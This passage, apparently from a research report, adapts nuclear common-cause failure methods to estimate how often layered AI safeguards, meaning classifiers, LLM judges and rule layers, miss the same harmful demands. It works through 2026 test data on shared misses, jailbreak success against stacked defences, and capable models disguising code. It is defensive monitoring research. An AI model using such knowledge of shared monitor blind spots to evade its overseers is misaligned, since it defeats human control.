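Some of the nuclear record could apply to AI. Technicians who skip a step or follow a bad procedure can disable several AI safeguards as easily as they can disable several pumps, and the priors for human error are at most about 25% below the generic ones. A prior also prevents a small sample from producing absurd estimates. If none of the ten events had been a triple miss, the events alone would have put α_3 at zero.

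These arguments justify using some prior, but not a weight of sixteen. A prior with the same averages and a total weight of 1 would also keep α_3 above zero, and its estimate of α_3 after the ten events in the example would be 0.37. The analyst can also check whether the prior conflicts with the test results. Under the 1998 prior, the chance of four or more triple misses in ten events is about 0.4%. A result this unlikely suggests that the safeguards do not behave like the equipment, and the analyst should then reduce the prior's weight or drop it instead of averaging the two.

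More data would eventually outweigh either prior. If 40% of events continued to be triple misses, the estimate of α_3 would reach 0.36 after about 134 events with the 1998 prior and about 525 with the 2021 prior.

### Nuclear advice and bounding values

Nuclear analysts who lack data for a component can use the generic prior unchanged or pool the component's record with those of similar equipment. The 2010 white paper recommends pooling when events are scarce, with equipment grouped by engineering and environmental considerations. AI developers could likewise pool results from several text classifiers, provided the classifiers faced AI models of similar capability.

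A developer can use a bounding value instead of estimating the parameters. The safest choice is to set β to 1, which treats the three safeguards as one. In the running example, the probability of joint failure is then 0.03, and no common cause can raise it as long as the miss probability is right. If 0.03 is acceptable, the analysis can stop there. If it isn't, this bound won't help the developer decide whether a third safeguard is worth including, because redundancy doesn't lower the probability of joint failure when β is 1.

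Nuclear analysts have often used a β of 0.1 as a rough first value when they had nothing better. For AI safeguards, that number is only a convention. Its familiarity is no reason to think that at most a tenth of misses are shared, so an analyst would need some other reason to treat it as an upper bound.

Analysts of digital controls often set another kind of bound by assuming that safety software meets SIL 4, the highest integrity level in IEC 61508, which allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) criticises the resulting estimates as overly conservative. The same assumption would be far too optimistic for an AI classifier that misses 3% of demands. A developer can claim the standard's failure rates only by meeting its strict requirements for how engineers design and check the software.

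### Checklists and cause-defence tables

Part 6 of IEC 61508 gives a method for setting β without failure data. An assessor answers questions about the physical separation of the channels, their diversity, the complexity and maturity of the design, the analysis of past failures, procedures, training, and environmental control and testing. Each answer is scored, and the total determines β. For logic units, such as the computers that process signals, β is 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%. For sensors and final elements such as valves, it is 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. The result is then adjusted for the number of channels, and halved when any one of three channels can perform the safety function alone.

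The checklist takes little effort to complete, and two assessors can compare their answers question by question. It also gives credit for measures that an AI developer can take, such as separate teams and better incident reviews. But the standard's checklist was written for common-cause failures of hardware. A capable model that disguises a harmful program does not damage hardware, and cable separation will not help a classifier recognise the program.

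It is also unclear which column an AI safeguard belongs in. A classifier runs on a computer, like a logic unit, but it detects danger, like a sensor. The choice of column alone changes β by a factor of two or more. The checklist's top value of 10% may also be too low, because the correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 between jailbreak defences described earlier suggest much stronger dependence. A low score may therefore falsely reassure a reviewer.

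Judgement plays an even larger role in British practice. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that analysts of the country's advanced gas-cooled reactors normally use beta factors from the Unified Partial Method, in which an assessor grades a system's defences in several categories and adds up the scores. Regulated industries therefore accept parameters not estimated directly from the equipment's own failures, although the people who designed this scoring could draw on experience of similar equipment.

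In a cause-defence table, the analyst lists possible shared causes of failure in the rows and existing protections in the columns, then judges how well each protection works against each cause. For AI safeguards, one cause might be a bad alarm threshold, and updating the safeguards on different days protects against it. Another might be a logging service that cuts off long files, and checking file lengths protects against that.

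An analyst can also use such a table to adjust test results. Suppose the logging service caused two of the four triple misses in the earlier example, and the developer adds a length check that should prevent 80% of such failures. The analyst can then remove 1.6 triple misses, leaving 2.4 among 8.4 events. The α_3 estimated from the events alone falls from 0.40 to 0.29. The 80% is a judgement, but the developer can test it by feeding long files through the repaired system.

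The table's weakness is that it covers only causes that someone has listed. It also works best for causes that a protection can block. "The model has become better at disguise" could be a row, but most of its entries would be guesses until someone tested the safeguards against a better model.

### Shared faults in nuclear software

Digital controls for nuclear plants are the closest engineering precedent, because their designers also face shared failures in software that has little or no operating history. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (2022), Shorthill, Bao and colleagues note that most common-cause models rely on operational data, and propose a version of the beta factor based on the software's attributes instead.

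Software fails when an input or other condition activates an existing defect, not through wear, so redundant copies fail together when they receive the same input. Different programs can also fail together. Shorthill and colleagues give a 1990 example in which four mathematics programs (MACSYMA, Maple, Mathematica and Reduce) produced the same wrong results, although different companies had written them in different languages. An AI safeguard's blind spot resembles such a defect, and the harmful demand that exploits it is the activating condition.

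The 2024 version of their method calculates the probability of a shared failure as φ × Q, where Q is the group's total failure probability and φ is the fraction of Q due to shared failures. The assessor grades seven defences: dissimilar inputs, understanding of the system, analysis and feedback, the human-machine interface, safety culture and training, control, and testing. Each grade carries points, and φ is the total divided by 100,000. φ is 0.76 if every defence gets the weakest grade, 0.024 if every defence gets the middle grade, and 0.00076 if every defence gets the strongest.

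For three AI safeguards that read the same text, the assessor might choose the weakest grade for inputs and the middle grade for everything else. Then φ is 0.26 and, with Q at 0.03, the chance of a shared failure is about 0.008. Changing only the inputs grade, from weakest to middle, would reduce that chance more than tenfold, to 0.0007.

The method covers some questions that hardware checklists neglect, especially whether the safeguards receive the same input, and its upper limit of 0.76 allows for strong dependence. But in every category, each grade is worth about 5.6 times as many points as the next stronger one. Such regular spacing looks designed, and there is no evidence that it fits AI safeguards. The method also assumes that a shared defect disables every component in the group. This is reasonable for identical copies of a program but probably too pessimistic for a classifier and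 a monitor with different training, since one may catch a demand that exploits the other's weakness.

The assessor may also need several values of φ. Shorthill and colleagues form a separate group for each combination of shared input, function and design. One common input, two functions and two designs give nine possible groups, and a third design raises the number to 21. Three AI safeguards built on different base models and doing different jobs could therefore require more than three judgements.

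BAHAMAS, another method from the same laboratory, uses details of how software was developed, including possible human errors and the quality of reviews, to estimate how likely defects are to remain in it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consideration for CCF Modeling* explains that the method can predict shared defects from shared details of the development process. An AI developer could use it for the ordinary software around the safeguards, such as the logging service or the code that applies alarm thresholds. It is less suitable for the classifier itself, because most of the classifier's misses come from what it learned in training rather than from programming errors.

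Defect reports can also substitute for operating history. Shorthill and colleagues classified reports from software projects by type of defect, then estimated how often each type led to each kind of unsafe action. Applying one project's figures to another can be risky. For one type of defect, the share linked to a particular unsafe action was 0.65 when researchers classified the reports by hand and 0.50 when a language tool classified reports from database software. The tool's figure for driver-assistance software was 1.0, but that project had only 107 reports, and the researchers suspected the sample was too small. AI developers who classify misses by type will also have small samples for rare types.

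EPRI (the Electric Power Research Institute) also has a method for estimating the failure rates of digital systems, which gives credit for defensive measures in their design and operation. Ma and colleagues report in a 2026 paper that the NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could supply parameters for digital systems. They distinguish failures of redundant software from single digital faults that disable several pieces of equipment. They recommend modelling these single faults explicitly in the system's logic, which is consistent with giving the logging fault its own event.

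### Asking experts

Experts can estimate the parameters directly, but elicitation takes time and money, and it is much more practical to ask each expert for one number than for several. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, observe that this is one reason for the beta factor's popularity.

The wording of the question matters because experts rarely think in ratio parameters. It is easier to ask about cases they can imagine:

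- Of 100 harmful programs that A misses, how many would B also miss?
- Of 100 that both A and B miss, how many would C also miss?

Suppose the experts' central answers are 20 and 50 out of 100. If A misses 3% of programs, the chance that all three miss a program is 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.003. The experts' answers already include coincidences and hard demands as well as shared faults, so the analyst should use the result directly rather than enter the 20% as β. Adding a separate common-cause term would count the shared faults twice.

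In a structured elicitation, experts answer separately before they see one another's views. In a Delphi study, they then see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Analysts can also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. For AI safeguards, a useful question would be how often two existing safeguards missed the same demands in an experiment whose results the experts have not seen.

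SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a risk-modelling methodology in 2025 that relies on elicitation. It divides a harmful scenario into steps, estimates the probability of each without AI, and then estimates how an AI model with given benchmark scores would change those probabilities. In an application to cyberattacks, human experts in a Delphi study and language models acting as experts both made these estimates, and a simulation combined them. This application estimated what attackers gain from AI, but the same procedure could produce judgements about safeguards.

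Elicitation can draw on everything the experts know, including unpublished incidents and failed designs. Its main weakness here is that no one has yet been able to learn from joint failures of safeguards against severe harms. Agreement among the experts may also mean little if they have all read the same few studies. This problem is worse with simulated experts, since language models tend to make similar mistakes.

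### Zero joint failures is not a zero probability

A developer may run many demands through all three safeguards without seeing a joint failure. The simplest estimate of its probability is then zero, which is almost certainly wrong. If the true probability is q, the chance of n demands in a row without a joint failure is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

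| Demands without a joint failure | 95% upper bound on joint failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 |
| 4,000 | 0.00075 |
| 111,000 | 0.000027 |

If three safeguards each miss 3% of demands and fail independently, the probability that all three miss the same demand is 0.000027. It would take about 111,000 demands without a joint failure to show that real safeguards do as well as this. After 4,000 such demands, the developer can say only that the joint failure probability is probably no more than 0.00075, which means joint failures account for at most 2.5% of each safeguard's misses.

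The bound holds only if the demands are independent of one another and typical of real use. If the 4,000 demands are small variations on ten basic attacks, they may contain little more information than ten demands, and ten clean demands support a bound no tighter than 0.26. The bound also applies only at the capability level of the model tested.

A prior can replace the zero with a positive estimate. Kelly and Hemphill describe estimators that add a fraction of an event to the observed count. Adding half an event gives 0.5/4,000, or 0.000125. Adding 0.175 of an event, which they also tested, gives 0.000044. The nearly threefold difference comes entirely from the prior, so an upper bound is a better main figure to report than either estimate.

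A uniform prior on the Greek letters can have a larger effect. Kelly and Hemphill report that Fleming, who introduced the beta factor, suggested one for groups of three. With no data, it sets both β and γ to 0.5, so a quarter of each component's failures disable the whole group. That may be a sensible precaution for AI safeguards, but it is hardly neutral. The formula also counts each failed component as separate evidence, so a single triple failure counts three times and the estimate looks more certain than it is.

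Kelly and Hemphill also compared the estimators by simulating failures from known probabilities, with the sparse data and dissimilar plants that analysts face in practice. The beta factor was conservative and sometimes overestimated the true probability by several orders of magnitude. The basic parameter method was best when the data contained at least one failure of every size. AI developers will often lack such data because complete failures, which are the most important, are also the rarest.

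The binomial failure rate model gave the best results when common-cause probabilities were extremely small. In this model, a shock reaches every component, and each then fails independently with probability p. This resembles a hard demand that gives every safeguard the same raised chance of a miss, so the model may suit AI safeguards better than one in which a shared cause always defeats a specific set of safeguards. But the binomial model underestimated the risk when failures did not follow its pattern. Corwin Atwood, who developed the model's estimators, had already found that it predicted too few complete failures, and he added "lethal" shocks that disable every component.

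The model also broke down on some sparse data. If all the recorded shared failures involve exactly two components, the basic version of the estimator sets p to zero, which would mean shocks never cause failures. Kelly and Hemphill found that this happened often in their simulation, and treated the estimator as unusable in those cases. An AI developer with a handful of double misses and no triple ones would have the same problem.

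### Presenting a result that rests on judgement

A single figure for joint failure doesn't show how much of it comes from measurement. In the elicitation example, the developer measured A's miss probability of 0.03, and the experts estimated the rest. Suppose the experts also give ranges: B misses between 5% and 50% of what A misses, and C misses between 30% and 80% of what gets past both.

| Input | Central value | Range | Joint failure across the range | Basis |
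|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's miss probability | 0.03 | 0.025–0.035 | 0.0025–0.0035 | Tests |
| B misses, given that A missed | 0.20 | 0.05–0.50 | 0.00075–0.0075 | Expert judgement |
| C misses, given that A and B missed | 0.50 | 0.30–0.80 | 0.0018–0.0048 | Expert judgement |

Each row changes one input and holds the others at their central values. The probability of joint failure is about 0.0004 with all three inputs at their low ends and 0.014 with all three at their high ends. Further tests of A alone would hardly narrow that range, while running A and B on the same demands would narrow it considerably. The sensitivity analysis therefore helps the developer decide what to test next.

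Working backwards from the decision is sometimes easier. If a regulator's limit is 0.001, then B and C together must catch all but one in thirty of the programs that A misses, because 0.001/0.03 is about 0.033. Reviewers can ask whether the evidence makes that believable, even if they cannot agree on β.

The analyst should also record where each number came from, including the version of any borrowed prior, the testing scheme it assumes and who made each judgement. Even the nuclear industry has lost track of such details. Ma and colleagues found that the official software still used the 2005 priors, although reports from 2007 onwards printed a newer set. For groups of three, the average α_3 was 0.0087 in the software and 0.0058 in the reports. They also could not reproduce one of the fitted curves in the 2010 white paper, despite its step-by-step instructions.

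## Estimating the parameters from AI safety tests

A developer without an operating history can count joint misses by running several safeguards on the same harmful demands. Researchers published several such tests in 2026, mainly to find out whether AI safeguards and judges fail independently. Developers can also use the counts from these tests to estimate β and the alphas, although choices made during the conversion can change the estimates considerably.

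### What the test has to record

Every safeguard has to judge every demand, including those that another safeguard has already blocked. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports such a test, in which five safeguards each judged the same 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take with its tools. Of these actions, 560 were dangerous enough to block. The safeguards were a layer of 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges.

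Testers know in advance which demands are harmful, but a company running a real system usually learns of a harmful action only when a safeguard catches it or someone notices the damage. Joint failures are therefore the events most likely to go unrecorded.

The testers also have to decide what counts as a miss. One judge approved 8 of the 560 dangerous actions and referred another 47 to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. An analyst should count them as catches only if the deployed system has someone to review them. The counts here treat referrals as catches unless stated otherwise.

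Labels can be wrong too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an AI grader decided whether each response was harmful. The grader changed its verdict 4.7% of the time when given the same response twice. It also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader judged 167 of those harmful. Counting these ungraded responses as harmless would have understated the attacks' success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

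A test can measure shared failures only if the safeguards sometimes fail. In n demands, a shared cause produces about n × β × Q_t joint misses. If Q_t is 0.03 and β is 0.1, that is about three joint misses in 1,000 demands. If Q_t were 0.001, the developer would need about 100,000 demands to see ten joint misses. Harder demands produce more misses, but they also make the test less like ordinary use.

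Finally, the testers should record which version of each model answered. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, an older version of one judge answered 50 of 112 batches, usually without notice. It judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one of the test's three collections but 32% in another. Without a record of the version used for each call, the experimenter could have mistaken a difference between versions for a difference between types of action.

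### Converting joint misses into β and α

Two of the judges, versions of Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. They had 29 misses in common. If their misses were independent, the expected number in common would be 59 × 59 / 560, or about 6.

Haiku and Opus both missed 29 actions, and each missed another 30 that the other caught. Each judge therefore shared 29 of its 59 misses, which gives a raw β of 0.49. At least one judge missed 89 actions, so the raw α_2 is 29/89, or 0.33.

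Some of the 29 shared misses must be coincidences, which the model already counts in its independent term. Subtracting all six expected coincidences would be too much, because that figure assumes that every miss is independent. The beta-factor formula for two safeguards gives the right correction:

βQ_t + ((1 − β)Q_t)² = 29/560, with Q_t = 59/560.

The solution is β = 0.46. About 27 of the shared misses then come from a common cause and about two are coincidences, and α_2 falls to 0.30. Rescaling the 1998 generic prior for nuclear equipment from groups of three components to groups of two gives an α_2 of about 0.05, so the two judges' value is about six times as high.

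The correction matters much more for the rule layer and the Opus judge.

| | Haiku and Opus judges | Rule layer and Opus judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by each | 59 and 59 | 75 and 59 |
| Misses shared | 29 | 7 |
| Shared misses expected by chance | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| α_2 from raw counts | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| α_2 without coincidences | 0.30 | 0 |

The rule layer and the judge shared slightly fewer misses than chance predicts, so there is no evidence of a common cause. An analyst who skipped the correction for chance would still report one, with a raw α_2 of 0.06, which is close to the nuclear value.

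Seven shared misses do not prove independence either. The 95% interval for that count runs from about 3 to 14, and at the upper end a common cause could account for about 14% of the judge's misses. Before collecting the final data, the experimenter set a standard for calling two safeguards independent, and no pairing of the rule layer with a judge met it.

The rule layer and the judge would also make a poor common-cause group, even though their overall miss rates are similar. The rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the collections and 53% in the third, which covered cloud services and other areas its rules did not target.

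*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* expresses dependence in "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent safeguards that would let the same share of demands through. For two safeguards with equal miss probabilities, this number is ln(joint miss probability) / ln(Q_t). The two judges together count as 1.3 layers, and the rule layer and Opus together count as about 2.1.

This measure changed less than the miss rates when the experimenter collected the verdicts again. Two collections with the same recorded version of Opus gave 48 and 72 misses, but pairs of judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers both times when referrals counted as misses. This offers some support for estimating Q_t separately from the ratios, as the common-cause models do. The support is limited because the results changed on 558 risky commands that another team collected. Every safeguard missed most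 of those commands, and pairs of the rule layer and a judge fell about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

### Adding a third judge

A third judge, Claude Sonnet, missed 95 of the dangerous actions. All three judges missed 26, although independence predicts only one. Subtracting the overlaps gives 49 actions that exactly one judge missed and 43 that exactly two missed. The raw alphas are therefore

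α_1 = 49/118 = 0.42,

α_2 = 43/118 = 0.36,

α_3 = 26/118 = 0.22.

Removing coincidences with the exact shock formulas, after averaging over the three judges, lowers α_3 to about 0.18. The 1998 generic prior has 0.026.

Of the 43 double misses, Haiku and Opus shared 3, Haiku and Sonnet 17, and Opus and Sonnet 23. Under a symmetric model, each pair would share about 14, so these alphas are averages that do not quite fit the actual group.

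The counts also show how much each safeguard adds. Haiku and Opus together let 29 dangerous actions through, and adding Sonnet would have stopped only three of them. Adding the rule layer to all three judges would have stopped 22 of the remaining 26. Adding a fourth judge, GPT-5.5, instead would have stopped 21, eight of them by referral to a human. If referrals count as misses, the three judges let 32 actions through. The rule layer would have stopped 28 of these and the fourth judge 13.

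Improving a safeguard can raise its β without making joint failure more likely. When the experimenter added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's misses in the third collection fell from 46 to 29. The judges had already caught all 17 of the newly blocked actions, so the rule layer still shared three misses with Sonnet, and the shared fraction of its misses rose from 6.5% to 10.3%. A reviewer who compared only these fractions might think the upgrade had made the system worse.

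### A beta factor for unequal agents

*More Agents, More Reliable?* adapts the beta factor to components with different failure rates. In its experiment, three AI models read saved web pages about chemicals and listed the official hazard statements. A majority vote decided which statements to keep.

The paper takes the shared failure probability as a fraction of the strongest agent's failure probability, Q_min. If β is that fraction, then

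Q_shared = β × Q_min,

and each agent a has an independent failure probability of

(Q_a − Q_shared) / (1 − Q_shared).

Unlike the symmetric model, this formula never makes joint failure more likely than a miss by the best safeguard alone. In the earlier example, A and B each miss 20% of demands and a rule layer misses 1%. A β of 0.5 then gives a shared probability of 0.005 and a joint failure probability of about 0.0052.

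The experiment itself used a vote that could fail in its own right. If V is the probability that the voting step fails, the system fails with probability

V + (1 − V) × Pr(at least two agents fail).

The researchers tested each model ten times on each of nine substances. For the seven substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. Assuming independent agents and V = 0.001, they estimated a system failure probability between 3.6% and 6.2%.

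Changing β hardly affected this result. Raising β from 0 to 1 moved the range to 3.6–7.2%, while raising V to 0.05 with β at zero moved it to 8.3–10.8%. But this low sensitivity follows from the formula, because the strongest agent rarely fails and the probability of a shared failure is therefore small even when β is 1. The formula has no term for a cause that makes only Gemini and Qwen fail, although two failures are enough to make the vote fail.

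The sample was also effectively smaller than 267 usable runs because failures clustered by substance. Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, whereas about three joint failures would be expected if they failed independently, but this is weak evidence about dependence. Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's from three others, and two such sets drawn at random from seven substances would have none in common 57% of the time. When the researchers treated each substance as one observation, the upper estimate for the voting system rose from 6% to 41%.

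### Three quantities called correlated failure

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* distinguishes three measurements that researchers often describe with the same words. Its experiment covered seven safeguards and 100 types of harmful request.

| Quantity | What the tester compares | Main result on the first target model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Which requests succeed when the attacker writes separate prompts for each safeguard | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards, leaving out one strong classifier |
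| Shared misses | Whether two safeguards miss the same prompt | Correlations from 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Failure of the whole system | How often an attacker gets past all the safeguards working together | 57% for six safeguards, against a prediction of 47% |

Most of the correlations for shared vulnerability, though high, do not exceed a baseline measured without any safeguard. The researchers ran the same attack repeatedly on the unprotected model, and the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. With a success rate of 74%, about 90% of the successes in one run recurred in another. Only five of the fifteen pairs of weaker safeguards exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026, which is less than the spread among the three estimates used for the baseline. The experiment therefore found no sign that any particular pair shared a weakness of its own.

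β is defined for the second quantity, where both safeguards face the same input. Even there, a high value can be misleading. Two of the safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so their misses matched exactly and their correlation was 1. They also matched the results with no safeguard at all. An analyst who reported a β of 1 might start looking for a shared fault, when in fact neither safeguard was doing anything. Testers can catch this by including the unprotected model in the comparison.

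A developer needs the third quantity. The 47% prediction came from counting the requests that succeeded against all six safeguards when each was tested separately. Attacks on the combined system succeeded more often, at 57%, partly because some safeguards change what the others receive. The best single safeguard let 65% through, so the other five reduced the attacker's success by only about 7 percentage points. When possible, a developer should attack the assembled system and use the measured success rate directly, using β and the alphas to help explain it.

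### How much comes from difficult cases

Differences in difficulty, discussed earlier, could account for most of the judges' shared misses. Suppose 100 of the 560 dangerous actions had been especially hard, and each of two judges missed 50 of those and 9 of the other 460. Even if the judges missed independently within each set, they would share about

50 × 50 / 100 + 9 × 9 / 460 = 25

misses. That is close to the 29 that Haiku and Opus shared, although β would be zero for the hard actions and zero for the easy ones.

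Researchers estimate this effect by measuring each case's difficulty and checking how much dependence remains among cases of similar difficulty. In the jailbreak experiment, the 71% share reported earlier came from the first target model. The share was 34% on a second target that resisted attacks better, and 48% when a different kind of attack was used on the first target.

The answer also depends on which safeguards are used to measure difficulty. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* used the verdicts of the remaining safeguards and found that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess shared misses. The estimate was 32% when those safeguards included the rule layer, whose misses reveal little about what is hard for language models.

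*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models that chose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Across six leading models, adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the average error correlation, from 0.465 to 0.467. But the paper measured difficulty with weaker models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. A question that confuses weak models may be easy for strong ones, so this measure could have missed much of what made questions hard for the leading models.

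An analyst therefore cannot treat a difficulty share from one experiment as a constant. It is safer to report the total joint miss rate first, then the part that a stated measure of difficulty explains. The remainder may include shared training errors or difficulty that the measure did not capture.

### What pairs can show about larger groups

Ghanem and Al-Bander infer a β of about 0.46 for AI auditors from different companies, using results from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine language models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The nine models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

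The calculation starts with the standard formula for the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Setting n to 9 and n_eff to 2 gives ρ = 0.44. Ghanem and Al-Bander then assume that each auditor misses 10% of faults, so two auditors both miss with probability

0.1² + 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.049.

In their common-shock model, a shared cause makes every auditor miss with probability g. Otherwise, each auditor misses independently with probability q. Matching the figures for one and two auditors requires g = 0.046 and q = 0.056. Dividing g by the single-auditor miss rate of 0.10 gives β = 0.46. They contrast this with IEC 61508's expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics.

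They also explain why the result is an upper limit, a point they credit to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. The same data fit a model with no shared shocks, in which some faults are harder to catch than others. Each fault has its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution (unrelated to the beta factor) with parameters 0.129 and 1.157, so most faults are easy to catch and a few are very hard.

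| Number of reviewers | All miss, common-shock model | All miss, difficulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two models predict exactly the same miss rates for one or two reviewers, so no amount of data about pairs can distinguish them. But they differ on whether adding more reviewers helps. Going from three reviewers to nine reduces joint misses by more than two thirds under the difficulty model, because each new reviewer has some chance of catching even a hard fault, but is pointless under the common-shock model, where the shared cause makes every reviewer miss the fault.

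Mixtures of the two also fit. The probability of a shock that defeats every reviewer could be anywhere between 0 and 4.6%. With a 1% shock probability, the model gives a 3.33% chance that three reviewers all fail, barely above the 3.20% without shocks. If everything else were known, about 1,300 demands would usually be enough to distinguish 4.65% from 3.20%, but distinguishing 3.33% from 3.20% would take about 145,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend testing panels of increasing size.

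Kohli reports that the nine models in the original panel had an average error rate of 32% and an average error correlation of 0.39. These figures give a β of 0.49, so the assumed 10% miss rate made little difference to the estimate. They also yield predictions for all nine models together.

| Model fitted to single and pair results | All nine wrong, per 1,000 items | All nine right, per 1,000 items |
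|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | less than 1 | 29 |
| Common shock | 158 | 116 |
| Varying difficulty | 47 | 288 |
| Measured | 51 | 290 |

The difficulty model fits well, while the common-shock model predicts three times as many complete failures as occurred. "Difficulty" here means anything that makes an item more likely to mislead all the models, including mistakes they learned from similar training data. It differs from ambiguity to people. Kohli found that human disagreement about an item explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel.

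That panel classified sentences, so it offers only indirect evidence about safeguards. The Haiku, Opus and Sonnet judges were tested on dangerous actions, so their results allow a more direct check. Based on their average single and pair miss rates, the common-shock model predicts 38 triple misses and the difficulty model predicts 29. The test found 26. This comparison is rough because the judges were not equally accurate, but it also favours the difficulty model.

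An analyst who has only pairwise data can still use the common-shock value as a cautious estimate, provided the safeguards are similar. But Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. Testers should therefore publish how often each combination of safeguards missed, so that others can calculate more than averages.

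### What tests cannot supply

Analysts have to estimate the real mix of demands from usage data. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, the collection on which the rule layer missed 53% made up 16% of the dangerous actions. If it made up half of real demands, the rule layer's overall miss rate would rise from 13% to about 30%. An analyst who knows the real mix can recalculate joint misses by weighting the rate for each type of demand by its share. *More Agents, More Reliable?* assumed that 80% of requests would concern substances with several hazard statements, without usage data to support the figure.

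An operating history also includes outages, staff shortages and bad updates, which a controlled test normally leaves out. In the chemical experiment, the vote failed only once, when an unplanned network error removed Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining models left out a hazard statement. The researchers' failure model had no term for a missing agent.

Test results also depend on the attacker. The tests in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, so the rule layer and the judge may not remain nearly independent against someone who studies both. In the jailbreak experiment, the strongest classifier let through 3% of one adaptive attacker's attempts but 19% of another's, even though the second attacker had about one thirtieth of the search budget. An evaluator could not predict the second attacker's higher success rate from a β measured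 against the first.

A test also cannot cover a capability level that no available model has reached. The 560 dangerous actions were fixed texts, so they could not become better disguised as AI models improved. A developer can repeat the test with actions written by each new model to see how the miss rates and the overlap have changed so far.

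## Modelling capability explicitly and keeping a common-cause term for the rest

Fixed ratios become inaccurate when capability changes because they combine two kinds of dependence. The analyst can instead model each safeguard's miss probability as a function of capability, and use the ratio parameters only for the shared causes that remain at a given capability level, such as a common base model or a faulty logging service.

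### The procedure

1. Choose capability levels. Existing AI models make convenient levels because the developer can test the safeguards against them. The scale should reflect skills that matter to the harm, such as disguising code, and it should reach the most capable model that the assessment covers.
2. Estimate each safeguard's miss probability at each level.
3. Apply a common-cause model within each level, using ratio parameters from tests at that level.
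4. Average over the levels only if the capability level is uncertain. If the developer has already tested the model, its own level is the only one that matters.

The second step is hardest for a model that does not exist yet. Suppose a safeguard missed 1%, 3% and 8% of demands from three successive releases. A straight line fitted to these probabilities predicts 11% for the next release. A straight line fitted to their log-odds, a common choice for quantities that must stay between 0 and 1, predicts 21%. Three points are too few to show which fit is right, and the second prediction makes three independent misses seven times as likely as the first. The analyst should therefore carry both predictions through the calculation.

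### The three safeguards again

Safeguards A, B and C again face a new model that has a 90% chance of being ordinary and a 10% chance of being much more capable. Each misses 1% of demands at the first level and 21% at the second. This time, a tenth of each safeguard's misses at either level come from a cause that defeats all three, so the within-level β is 0.1. The probability of joint failure at level c is

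βp(c) + ((1 − β)p(c))³.

| | Ordinary model | Capable model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this level | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| One safeguard misses | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| A shared cause defeats all three | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.0030 |
| Three separate misses coincide | 0.0000007 | 0.0068 | 0.0007 |
| All three miss | 0.0010 | 0.0278 | 0.0037 |

The average has two parts:

βE[p] + (1 − β)³E[p³] = 0.0030 + 0.0007.

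The first part depends only on the average miss probability, so uncertainty about capability leaves it unchanged. Capability affects only the second part, which covers the 90% of misses that the safeguards do not share. If every model had a miss probability of 0.03, the second part would be 0.00002.

If the analyst takes β from a record that mixes the two capability levels, they count capability twice. In such a record, two safeguards miss together with probability 0.0066, and the beta-factor formula gives a β of 0.20, half of which comes from the difference between the models. Applying 0.20 within each level and then averaging gives a joint failure probability of 0.0065, which is 1.8 times too high.

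Separating the two parts also lets the developer estimate the benefit of removing the shared cause. Joint failure would become more than a thousand times less likely for the ordinary model, but for the capable model the probability would fall only from 0.0278 to 0.0068, because each safeguard would still be weak on its own.

When the question concerns many demands, the analyst should also average over capability last. Calculating the chance of at least one joint failure in 100 demands at each capability level and then averaging gives 18%, whereas starting from the average per-demand probability of 0.0037 gives 31%.

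### Whether the within-level ratio stays constant

The example uses the same β at both capability levels, which is a strong assumption. It implies that a shared cause defeats all three safeguards 21 times as often when the model is more capable. A logging service that cuts off one file in a thousand would do so at the same rate for either model, because its faults don't depend on how well the model disguises code. A blind spot that the safeguards share might defeat them 21 times as often, or even more often, if the more capable model finds it more often.

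| Assumption about the capable model | β | Probability that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failures stay at one demand in a thousand | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| The ratio stays the same | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| The ratio rises | 0.3 | 0.066 |

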